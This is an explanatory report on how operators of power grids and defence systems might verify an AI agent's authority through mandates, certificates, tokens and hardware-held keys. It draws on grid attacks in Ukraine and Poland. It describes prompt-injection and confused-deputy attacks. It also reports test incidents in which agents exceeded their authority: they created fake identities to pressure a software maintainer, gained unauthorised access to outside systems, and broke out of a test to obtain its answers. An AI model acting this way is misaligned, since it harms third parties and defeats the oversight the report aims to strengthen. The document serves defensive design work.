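# Verifying the authority of AI agents in critical infrastructure and defence

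## What it means for an AI agent to hold authority and to prove it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose actions and carry them out through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database query, an email account or a command to an industrial controller. The agent reads an instruction, collects more information, takes a step, checks the result and repeats the cycle. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a body that develops login standards), points out that a person who clicks a button in a conventional program leaves a clear record of what they wanted, while an agent may have only a typed sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. This difference matters for authority because the agent must work out from such material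 how far its permission extends.

Authority is the right to perform a given action, granted by someone entitled to grant it. It differs from capability, since an agent with a network connection to a substation may be able to operate every switch there without having authority over any of them. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and research, that software has no legal standing of its own. An agent's authority therefore has to start with its principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. Proving authority means supplying evidence that another system can check for itself. The agent's own account is not enough, because a language model can produce the sentence "the engineer approved this" whether or not the engineer did.

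### The systems at stake

Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power grids, water plants and railways. Small industrial computers are wired to valves, pumps and relays, and control-room software collects their readings and sends them commands. Operators keep this equipment for decades and put safe, continuous running ahead of secrecy. Some older industrial protocols, such as Modbus, have no field for proving the sender's identity, so a controller using them carries out any well-formed command it receives. Any check on authority must therefore happen before the command reaches the controller.

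Defence systems cover a wider range, from supply databases and maintenance planning to sensors, uncrewed vehicles, command-and-control software and weapons. Armed forces already grant authority through a chain of command, in which each order comes from a person whose rank or post entitles them to give it. This is hard to extend to software because forces separate their networks by classification level, share some with allies, and expect an enemy to jam others.

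Suppose a crew working for an electricity distributor, the company that runs the local lines between the high-voltage grid and its customers, needs a line dead so that it can replace an insulator. The distributor's agent holds a grant to open a circuit breaker, a heavy switch that interrupts the current when opened and restores it when closed. The grant allows the agent only to open breaker 14 at a particular substation, between 13:00 and 15:00, on behalf of the control-room engineer in charge of the job, whom it names. The agent may not open breaker 15, which might feed a hospital, or close breaker 14 again, which could kill someone on the crew. Once breaker 14 is open, the crew will still lock it open, test the line and earth it before touching anything.

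### Identifying, authenticating, authorising

Identification is a claim about who is acting, for instance that a request comes from the distributor's switching agent. Authentication tests that claim, usually with a secret that only the real agent can use. Authorisation is the decision whether the party that passed the test may do what it asks.

Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. Flanagan wrote the paper after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. A service can also sometimes establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. Flanagan counts that as protection for a person whose agent books a flight around a medical condition. An electricity distributor would want to know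 who gave the authority, because investigators will need the engineer's name if breaker 14 opens at the wrong moment. Flanagan gives liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents.

The quickest way to put an AI agent to work is to let it log in as an engineer. If the agent then opens a breaker, the control system records that the engineer opened it, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them did. South argues for replacing this impersonation with delegated authority, in which the agent shows what permission it has received and remains distinguishable from the person who gave it. Most offices do not yet work this way. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys and the rest let them inherit human credentials.

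### Signatures, certificates and tokens

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign a message, software condenses it into a short fingerprint and combines that fingerprint with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, so changing even one digit makes it fail. This assumes that working out the private key from the public one would take more computing than any attacker has. A valid signature shows only that the signer had control of the private key, and the signer may have had no right to give the order. A recorded command also still has a valid signature if someone resends it the next day, so designers usually add a time or serial number that the receiving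 system will accept only once.

A certificate ties a public key, which on its own is an anonymous number, to its holder's name. It is a short document, signed by a certificate authority, that contains the key, the name and the dates between which the certificate is valid. The receiving system stores the authority's public key in advance, so it can check the certificate of a party it has never dealt with before. Web browsers check a bank's site this way. A distributor could run its own certificate authority for its staff and machines. The systems that accept credentials from one issuing authority form a trust domain, and a certificate from outside that domain is of little use until the two organisations agree to recognise each other's certificates.

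An access token carries permission. A program obtains it from an authorisation server and presents it with each request. Many of the prompts that ask whether an app may read a calendar use a standard called OAuth. An OAuth token is often a signed block of text that names the issuer, the user, the service that should accept it, the permitted operations and the expiry time. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents carrying such tokens across networks and tools expose their owners to a growing risk of theft. One remedy is to tie the token to a private key, so that a thief would need both. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*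 (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines are for government agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

None of these is yet a mandate, meaning a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when. A token can serve as one if its fields are precise enough. A token that permits "switching" without further detail would be too broad, since it would cover every breaker the distributor owns.

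### What a verifier has to ask

The verifier is the system that receives the agent's request and decides whether to allow it. South reduces that decision to one question: may this agent do this, for this party, now? Splitting it into four questions helps, because a request that passes any three may still have to be refused.

| Question | Evidence in the breaker example | A request that fails on this point alone |
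|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | A signature made with a key that only the switching agent can use | Another program has copied the mandate and presents it as its own |
| Who granted its authority? | The engineer's signature, and the distributor's record that she may order switching on this breaker | A clerk in billing has signed an otherwise perfect mandate |
| Does the grant cover this act? | The mandate lists breaker 14 and the operation "open" | The agent asks to close breaker 14 |
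| Is the grant still in force? | The time is between 13:00 and 15:00, and nobody has withdrawn the mandate | The agent asks at 14:10, after the engineer called off the job at 14:00 |

Answering the second question takes more than checking the signature, which shows that the engineer issued the grant but not that she was entitled to. The verifier has to check her entitlement against a list that the distributor keeps elsewhere. A grant can also pass along a delegation chain, for example from the engineer to a planning agent and then to the switching agent. The verifier then has to check every link in the chain and confirm that each holder passed on no more authority than it had received, a rule called attenuation.

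Existing technology is most advanced on the first question. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards and guidance documents, mostly with office and cloud computing in mind. They judged only one entry ready for production, SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work, which give running programs short-lived identities. In their assessment, OAuth handles a grant made directly by a person to one agent but cannot trace authority through a chain of delegation.

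Four good answers would establish only that the agent *may* open breaker 14 at 13:20, not that it should. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so proving an agent's identity doesn't establish what it will do next, as Otsuka and colleagues stress. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a work order. The agent then follows those instructions using its genuine credentials. This is a new form of the old "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a trusted program into using its own. A narrow mandate doesn't prevent this, but it limits the damage. The hidden instruction might make the agent open breaker 14 at a bad moment within the two hours, but the verifier, if it works correctly, would stop the agent from opening breaker 15.

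### From AI identifiers to the NIST project

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving identifiers to individual instances of AI systems, down to a single chat session. People dealing with an instance could then look up information about it, and an investigator would know whom to approach after an incident. This proposal mainly addresses which agent is acting. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025), Tobin South and colleagues addressed how an agent is given authority. They suggested extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on it, so that a user could give an agent limited permissions that others could trace back to the user. South was also lead editor of an OpenID Foundation paper in October 2025, which found that existing standards work well while an agent stays inside one trust domain and the user is present,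 but may fall short when the agent crosses between organisations or works unattended.

NIST took up the subject in February 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what mechanisms an agent might use to "prove its authority to perform a specific action". They also ask how an organisation can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and how the agent's identity should connect to that of the human who approves its actions. They suggest standards to try, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and leave the questions for the project to answer.

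Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. In mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (US agencies have written "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026.) The centre has released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. A draft project description is still to come.

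The August blog post draws on the same comments and on NIST's talks with people in the field, and it mostly describes bad habits. People share their own passwords with agents, so no one can tell which of the two acted. They equip agents with long-lived keys that work for anyone who finds them, and leave those keys in configuration files and logs. They grant far more access than the task needs, or run the agent inside an employee's computer account. NIST also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because people who face constant requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. Such approvals are poor evidence that a person meant to authorize the action.

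NIST concludes that work on agent identity should build on established identity standards. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus among respondents to a separate NIST consultation on securing agents that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right base but incomplete for agents. Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson were among those calling for unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation (the withdrawal of a credential before it expires) at machine speed. Some of these firms sell identity products, so their support for extending the existing approach is not neutral.

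Booth and colleagues propose three use cases: agents that help staff with everyday work such as calendars and policy documents, agents that analyse security data and may act on it, and agents that write and deploy software. The security agents come closest to operational technology, since a mistake by one could take a system out of service, but none of the three involves running a physical process like those in a substation. The first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources and concentrates on enterprises, where an organisation has more control over its agents and the systems they reach. The distributor's own agent, running on its own servers, would fit that assumption fairly well, but an unfamiliar contractor's agent asking to open the same breaker probably would not.

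## Why operators would need proof of authority, and the case for keeping agents out

The argument for making an AI agent prove its authority has four premises. Physical equipment reacts quickly, and some of what it does is hard to undo. Many industrial controllers carry out any well-formed command, whoever sends it. The material an agent reads can steer it into acts that nobody asked for. The operator is accountable for the result regardless. If all four hold, the agent's authority has to be checked before its command reaches the equipment, because the equipment won't check it. But the evidence for these premises comes partly from attacks on electricity systems, described below, that people carried out, and partly from security tests, unrelated to power lines or water plants, in which AI agents overstepped their authority.

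### Fast effects and slow repairs

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. A US government team interviewed staff at the companies, and its ICS-CERT alert, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, puts the three attacks within 30 minutes of one another and attributes the switching to "multiple external humans". AI played no part. At one distributor, 30 substations lost their connection for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff.

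The distributors switched to manual operation and restored supply within hours, but repairs took longer. The intruders had corrupted the firmware, or built-in software, of devices that connect substation equipment to the network, leaving them beyond recovery. Two months later the distributors were still operating under constraints. E-ISAC rated the effect on the power system as a whole as low, but acknowledged that the companies themselves would probably call it high or critical.

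Opening a breaker is fairly easy to reverse, but overwriting a device's firmware may not be. This suggests that an agent's permission to change software should have tighter limits than its permission to open a breaker, even if opening a breaker sounds more alarming.

Poland had a similar experience on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by the national incident response team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. At the farms, the attacker damaged the controllers that link each site to the grid company. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid company could no longer control them remotely. At the large plant, security software blocked a program designed to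 destroy data.

An attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant became public only in August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, an attacker switched the plant's controllers to STOP, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restarted the plant quickly enough that none of the roughly 50,000 residents it serves lost heat. The follow-up does not mention AI. The attack on the farms was at least partly automated, but it looks more like a simple script than an AI agent, because it worked through devices in order of their network addresses and stopped working through a group of them after one failure.

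### Controllers that accept any command

Putting a controller into STOP mode is a normal function. *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, a blog post by the network-forensics company Netresec, points out that an attacker with this kind of access to the Polish plant did not need to exploit a vulnerability and could issue "normal" commands.

Operators have traditionally made up for this by isolating controllers. If no outsider can reach a controller, it matters less that the controller doesn't check who is sending it commands. The Polish attacker got round the isolation by breaking into a firewall at a wind farm, moving from there to a mobile router, and using the router to enter a private mobile network that the grid company ran for its own equipment. On that network they found a controller belonging to the heat plant, logged in with the factory password and tunnelled into the plant's control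 network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route. The private network let any connected device communicate with any other, a configuration that turned out to be common in Poland. CERT Polska now advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted.

In Ukraine, the distributors did have logins, but the attackers got through with valid credentials they had apparently stolen beforehand. Langner, a control-system expert, summarised the final stage as a power engineer or two flipping the right breakers in a live session, and inferred that no protective logic would have blocked them. Once a session was open, every command in it went through, and nobody had to show an order to open that particular breaker at that particular time.

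A mandate would fill this gap. If each switching command had needed its own signed grant, a stolen login would not have been enough to disconnect 30 substations, because the attackers would also have needed the key that signs the grants. E-ISAC estimates that they spent six months or more inside the networks, so they might well have found the key if the distributors had kept it on an ordinary office computer.

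A sceptic could fairly reply that much simpler measures would have helped. At the Polish farms, the attacker relied heavily on factory passwords. Where somebody had changed the password on an operator's computer, the attacker couldn't get in and the computer survived. Some of the damaged controllers could have checked a digital signature before accepting new firmware, but CERT Polska found that nobody had switched the feature on and that a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway. Both attacks show that a controller carrying out a command is no evidence that the command was legitimate, though neither shows that ordinary access control is useless.

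### Agents tricked into using their own authority

The most detailed official treatment of agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance covers agents built on large language models in ordinary IT systems and refers readers elsewhere for operational technology. It sorts the risks into five kinds and gives a made-up scenario for each.

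| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Scenario in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires, or someone takes over its identity | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | A customer-support agent keeps relying on old permissions after an attacker takes over one of its components |
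| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs, because a user asked it to |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents flood the system with repeated tasks, then accept one another's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which component or decision caused the outcome | Several agents together approve a wrong payment |

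The procurement scenario illustrates the confused deputy problem. A company lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent wide access and reviews that access only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the company is slow to notice.

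The system that receives the payment order confirms that the *agent* is allowed to pay, but nobody checks whether the party behind the request had any right to ask. At the electricity distributor, the attacker might be a contractor who can file work orders but has no right to order switching. If the switching agent has standing permission to operate every breaker, a false work order could cause it to open breaker 15. If its mandate covered only breaker 14, the agent would have no authority over breaker 15 for the contractor to exploit.

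Prompt injection makes this kind of trick easier to attempt, because the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. In one example from the guidance, an email-monitoring agent follows instructions in a phishing message and downloads malware. A conventional program that reads work orders can also mishandle bad data, but its designers decide in advance which fields count as instructions. A language model receives instructions and data as the same stream of text, and filters catch only some hidden instructions. According to the guidance, controls on input can "partially mitigate" the common risks.

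### Agents that go too far without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone trying to trick it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with agents using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

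The test conditions were unusual because AISI had left internet access on and had the developers' safety filters switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not determine how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

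An agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. An investigator would then have learned little from an account name about which agent had acted.

Other tests have produced similar results. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems, three of which were found in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an OpenAI test in which models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers.

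None of these agents controlled physical equipment, and an electricity distributor can't use the incidents to estimate how often its own agent would misbehave. But they broaden the third premise, because an agent can go outside its task by persisting with it as well as by following a hidden instruction. Suppose the switching agent finds that breaker 14 has jammed. It might try to cut power to the line another way, by opening a breaker further up the network, and black out a whole district. A check against the mandate would stop that command whether the idea came from an attacker or from the agent itself.

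### Who answers for the result

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states the fourth premise directly: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," meaning the physical safety of people and property. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the principles for owners of critical infrastructure. The principles are voluntary and don't decide who would be liable in court, but they leave operators little room to blame the software.

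An operator has to know who performed an act before it can answer for it. At the second Polish plant, contractors were doing maintenance on the morning of the attack, and the plant's managers assumed a contractor had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the others that day, and the investigation took more than three months. By then the staff had reset the controllers to get the plant running, which erased the controllers' logs, and the attacker had wrecked the device used to get in.

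A utility that already had an AI agent on its control network would have had to work out whether the STOP command came from the contractor, the agent, someone who had tricked the agent, or an outsider. Few utilities may be ready to do that. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, but it fits what the two sets of guidance identify as a weakness of AI systems in general.

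### The case for keeping agents out

The introduction to the May 2026 guidance states that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities, but gives no examples. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Both statements can be true if agents are now only doing work such as sorting tickets and drafting reports. But the guidance also recommends signed commands, credentials issued for a single privileged use, registries of approved agents, evidence of which code is running, a fresh decision on each request and thorough logs. For high-stakes actions, it recommends human approval on top of agreement among several agents. An organisation that kept strictly to low-risk tasks would need much less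 than this, so the agencies seem to expect many organisations to use agents for riskier work.

If agents are fit only for low-risk work, an operator might reasonably conclude that they don't belong in the control room. The case for keeping them out is strong, partly because operators have alternatives. CISA tells owners to consider whether an established capability meets their need before they turn to AI. Conventional automation has run power stations for decades, and it responds the same way each time it receives the same input, so engineers can test it on that basis. The May guidance also includes the option of dropping or simplifying the repetitive process that the agent would have taken over.

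If an engineer can describe a task precisely enough for a narrow mandate, an ordinary program can often do it. Opening breaker 14 between 13:00 and 15:00, for example, doesn't require a language model. An agent is most useful for open-ended tasks, such as restoring supply after a storm, where the engineer can't list the permitted breakers in advance. The mandate must then be so broad that it protects little, or the agent must repeatedly ask for permission.

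The second objection is that an authorised decision can still be unsound. A valid mandate could let an agent open breaker 14 even if another line has just failed and left that breaker carrying a hospital's only supply. CISA notes that AI can invent plausible but false information, and concludes that systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It also tells owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a model may respond too slowly for the process and partly because problems can escalate before staff notice. A signed mandate solves none of these problems, and could make them worse if a tired engineer assumes that an authorised action has also been checked.

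Verification also carries a risk, because any mechanism that can refuse commands can refuse them from authorised people. The Polish attacker set passwords on the controllers after stopping them, so staff could not restart them without wiping them. An engineer facing an emergency may have no time to repair a faulty certificate.

Staff may also be unable to take over if agents have to be withdrawn. In Ukraine the distributors fell back on manual operation, but CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills this requires. If an operator let agents handle switching for ten years and then had to withdraw them, it might have few people who remembered how to do the job.

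CISA's preferred arrangement avoids much of the problem because the control network pushes data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. In CISA's worked example, an AI system for a fictional generator is meant to predict failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%, and people decide what to do with the predictions. An agent in this position can give bad advice but cannot operate a breaker, so the controller never has to check its authority.

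### What the sectors use AI for in 2026

The published evidence on electricity companies mostly fits that cautious arrangement. In October 2026, Wilden reported uses including ranking maintenance work and forecasting demand, and named uneven outputs and the difficulty of auditing them as obstacles to wider use. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM, which runs a large part of the US grid, and the utility Duke Energy are having some success using AI to handle requests to connect new power sources, which is planning work. Many of these systems may not be agents, since a forecasting model produces a number and takes no action. CISA makes the same distinction in its survey of uses, where predictive models are typical near the equipment and language models in business systems, possibly working on exported data.

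Plans for the control room are more ambitious. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This money is for development, and the announcement doesn't show that any grid runs on such tools. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), published in November, Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control and cyber security. Siemens Energy sells control systems, so this is evidence of what a supplier wants to offer.

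There is less public evidence from defence, perhaps partly because of secrecy. The clearest examples concern the defence of computer networks. AFCEA International's *2026 TechNet Cyber Innovation Showcase* (2026), a collection of pitches for a conference of military officials and suppliers, includes a statement from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the US military's networks. DISA wrote that it was "exploring" agents to coordinate cyber defence, that the industry lacked mature standards for governing them, and that agents might otherwise act outside their intended scope. It asked suppliers how they were limiting agents' access.

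One of those suppliers, ECS Federal, described the agents in its own security centre, which serves several customers. Analysts there had each been handling more than 2,500 alerts a month. The company says its agents now investigate every alert at once and close 70% of the routine ones without an analyst. These figures come from a document meant to win business, but they describe agents already in use. An agent that closes alerts holds serious authority even if it operates no machinery, because an alert closed by mistake may leave an intruder in the network.

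None of these sources documents an AI agent that opens breakers, doses a water supply or directs a weapon. The available evidence therefore does little to overturn the case for keeping agents away from direct control of equipment, but it weakens the case for keeping them out of the organisation altogether. The Australian Signals Directorate judges that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders, and it encourages organisations to keep exploring them, starting with lower-risk uses and extending their autonomy later. A plausible next step is a security agent that is allowed to disconnect a suspicious computer, and in a substation that computer might be the one engineers use to monitor the breakers.

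Operators may not be the only ones who decide whether to admit agents. CISA reports that manufacturers are building AI into industrial devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work, and tells owners to expect devices with AI features for modifying control. It advises them to demand details in the contract and a way to switch the features off. An operator that bans agents from its control room must also be able to recognise one. If an engineer lets an agent use her login, a system that checks only the login will admit the agent despite the ban. CISA therefore wants logs to identify AI separately from users and ordinary machines.

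## How a system establishes which agent is acting

If the electricity distributor doesn't want its switching agent to borrow an engineer's login, it has to give the agent its own identity. The most mature way to do this comes from cloud computing, where companies run thousands of small programs that start, stop and move between machines, and that must verify one another's identity without anyone typing a password. SPIFFE is a set of standards for identifying such programs, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for AI agents, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production. Their experience is with ordinary server software, which is quite different from an AI agent on a substation's control network.

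### Registering the agent and its owner

The distributor first has to decide what to identify. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained weights), the configured agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), and the workload (one running copy on one machine). A single model could power both the switching agent and a billing chatbot. SPIFFE assigns identities to workloads.

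An administrator first adds a registration entry to the SPIRE server, the central system that issues identities. As SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains, an entry holds a name (the SPIFFE ID), properties the program must have (the selectors) and a parent ID, which ties the program to an approved machine. The entry for the switching agent might require a certain user account and software image on the control-room server.

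None of those fields identifies the person who is accountable for the agent, so the distributor has to record that separately. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry group that wants a recorded owner for every identity issued to a program. Owners are easy to lose track of when there are many such identities, and the same survey cites an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one.

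The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend refusing any agent or key missing from a trusted registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. The comparison should reveal retired agents that still have an entry and running agents that nobody registered. SPIRE does part of this automatically, because a program that matches no entry gets no credential. But the refusal only works if every system the agent can reach requires such a credential. For example, an unregistered agent could still use the factory password on a controller that accepts it.

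### From a running program to a credential

A program that has just started needs a secret to prove what it is, but whoever hands out the secret has to know what the program is first. Instead of leaving a password in a configuration file, SPIRE relies on things that can vouch for the program, such as the machine's security chip and its operating system. It also needs a helper program on every machine. (SPIFFE calls the helper an "agent", but it contains no AI.) Adapted to the switching agent, the sequence in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* runs like this:

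1. The helper proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. It might use a private key locked in the machine's security chip, or a join token, a code that an installer enters and that works only once.
2. The server gives the helper its own certificate and the list of programs entitled to run on that machine.
3. The helper creates a key pair for each program on the list, and the server signs a certificate for each.
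4. The switching agent starts up and asks the helper for its identity, without presenting any password.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, which user account it runs under and where its file is stored, and compares the answers with the registration entries.
6. If they match, the helper hands over the certificate and its private key. If they don't, the program gets nothing.

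The fourth step is deliberate, although it looks like a security hole. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes the helper's interface as unauthenticated by design, which is why the helper and the programs it serves must run on the same machine. The arrangement is therefore only as trustworthy as the operating system that answers the helper's queries. An intruder with full control of the control-room server could make another program look like the switching agent.

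The certificates are short-lived and SPIRE renews them automatically, so a stolen one soon becomes useless, although cancelling one early is a separate problem. The SPIRE server has to stay reachable for this to work. *AIP* also notes that SPIRE needs dedicated infrastructure, including registration servers and certificate authorities. A large grid company could run these easily, but a small water utility with a couple of IT staff might struggle.

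### Proving possession on each connection

A certificate is public, so presenting one doesn't prove identity. When the switching agent connects to the gateway in front of the breakers, each side sends its certificate and then signs data from that connection with its private key. This is called mutual TLS, a two-way version of the protocol that secures websites. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded exchange, because each connection produces different data to sign.

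Mutual TLS protects one connection at a time. If the agent's request passes through a planning server on its way to the gateway, the gateway receives the planning server's certificate, not the agent's. Otsuka and colleagues describe a remedy from WIMSE, a related standards effort, in which the agent also signs each request. The signature travels with the request and covers the operation, the address, the time and a number used only once. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly wants a fresh proof before every privileged call. For a breaker this seems well worth the small delay, since a session the agent opened at 13:00 may be under someone else's control by 13:20.

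A simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) shows the benefit of requiring any identity at all. Each simulated agent had a key pair, and its name was a hash, or short fingerprint, of its public key, so no agent could choose another's name. Without defences, the system stopped an attacker who had no credentials only 20% of the time, when the AI model happened to refuse the request. With signed requests, it stopped that attacker every time. This result is close to true by definition, since a signature check will always stop someone who can't produce a signature, but it shows how little protection the model's own judgement gave. The check does not stop an attacker who has stolen a key or slipped instructions into a work order.

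Standards for applying these methods to AI agents are still in draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force's main proposal, AIMS, combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that the proposal's security considerations section still read "TODO Security". They also report that the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

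SPIRE gives the private key to the program that will use it. This is risky for an AI agent, because the program reads untrusted text and may start other programs that can read its files. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged, protect them poorly or share them between agents. Sharing a key also makes it harder to tell from the records which agent acted, and withdrawing the key stops every agent that uses it.

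Software development has the best evidence of how easily keys leak. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools already installed there to search for them. It also cites a survey of GitHub, a code-sharing site, that found 24,008 exposed secrets in configuration files that connect agents to their tools. Of these secrets, 2,117 still worked.

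Ganesan's design adapts passkeys, the keys that let people sign in to websites with a fingerprint or a phone's screen lock. A passkey needs a human gesture every time, so an unattended agent can't use one. In the new design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf when asked, so the agent never has access to the keys.

The system uses four kinds of key. The human approver has a passkey. The authenticator has one key that identifies it and another for signing its records. The agent has a different credential key for each service it uses, so its key for the maintenance database would not work at the breaker gateway.

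To register with a service, the agent's software gets a random number from it. The authenticator creates a new key pair in the hardware and produces signed evidence, tied to that number, of where the key is stored. A named person then reads a plain-language description of what the agent may do and signs it with a passkey. The service checks all this and links the agent's public key to the person's account. Each later request carries a signature over the service's address, a fresh challenge and the requested action. Ordinary software reads the address from the live connection, so a manipulated model can't get a signature for one service and use it at another.

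Services would not need to understand every make of security chip, because the design sorts the evidence into four assurance levels.

| Level | Where the key is | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | Another program may copy the key |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without separate hardware, or the agent has only a cloud platform's identity | Someone who takes over the system may take the key |
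| AL2 | In a dedicated security chip | Malware on the machine can't copy the key but may try to get signatures from it |
| AL3 | In a protected part of the processor that also isolates the agent's code | The agent may still follow hidden instructions in what it reads |

The distributor could require AL2 for opening a breaker, which an ordinary computer with a security chip can typically reach.

Every signature also contains a counter that must increase each time. If someone cloned a key, the two copies would eventually send a number that the service had already received, and the service would cancel the credential. This is sensible for publishing software, but it might backfire on a control network, because two genuine requests that arrive in the wrong order would look like cloning and could lock the agent out in the middle of a job.

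Ganesan has not built the full system and reports no measurements. By Ganesan's own estimate from incident reports, the design would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. Ganesan also acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process asked for a signature. The authenticator therefore has to check whether it launched the process itself, and an intruder with administrator rights can defeat that check. The paper does not cover physical attacks on the hardware, which matter for unattended substations, where an attacker may have hours of undisturbed access to the equipment.

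### Copies and sub-agents

Copying an AI agent takes seconds, and the copy is as genuine as the original. Otsuka and colleagues note that one configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. Under SPIRE, two copies on the same machine that match the same entry would receive the same stored certificate. This is harmless for interchangeable web servers, but two copies of the switching agent may have read different work orders and have different memories, so an investigator would need to know which one sent the command. The distributor could run each copy under its own user account, with its own entry, or forbid a second copy.

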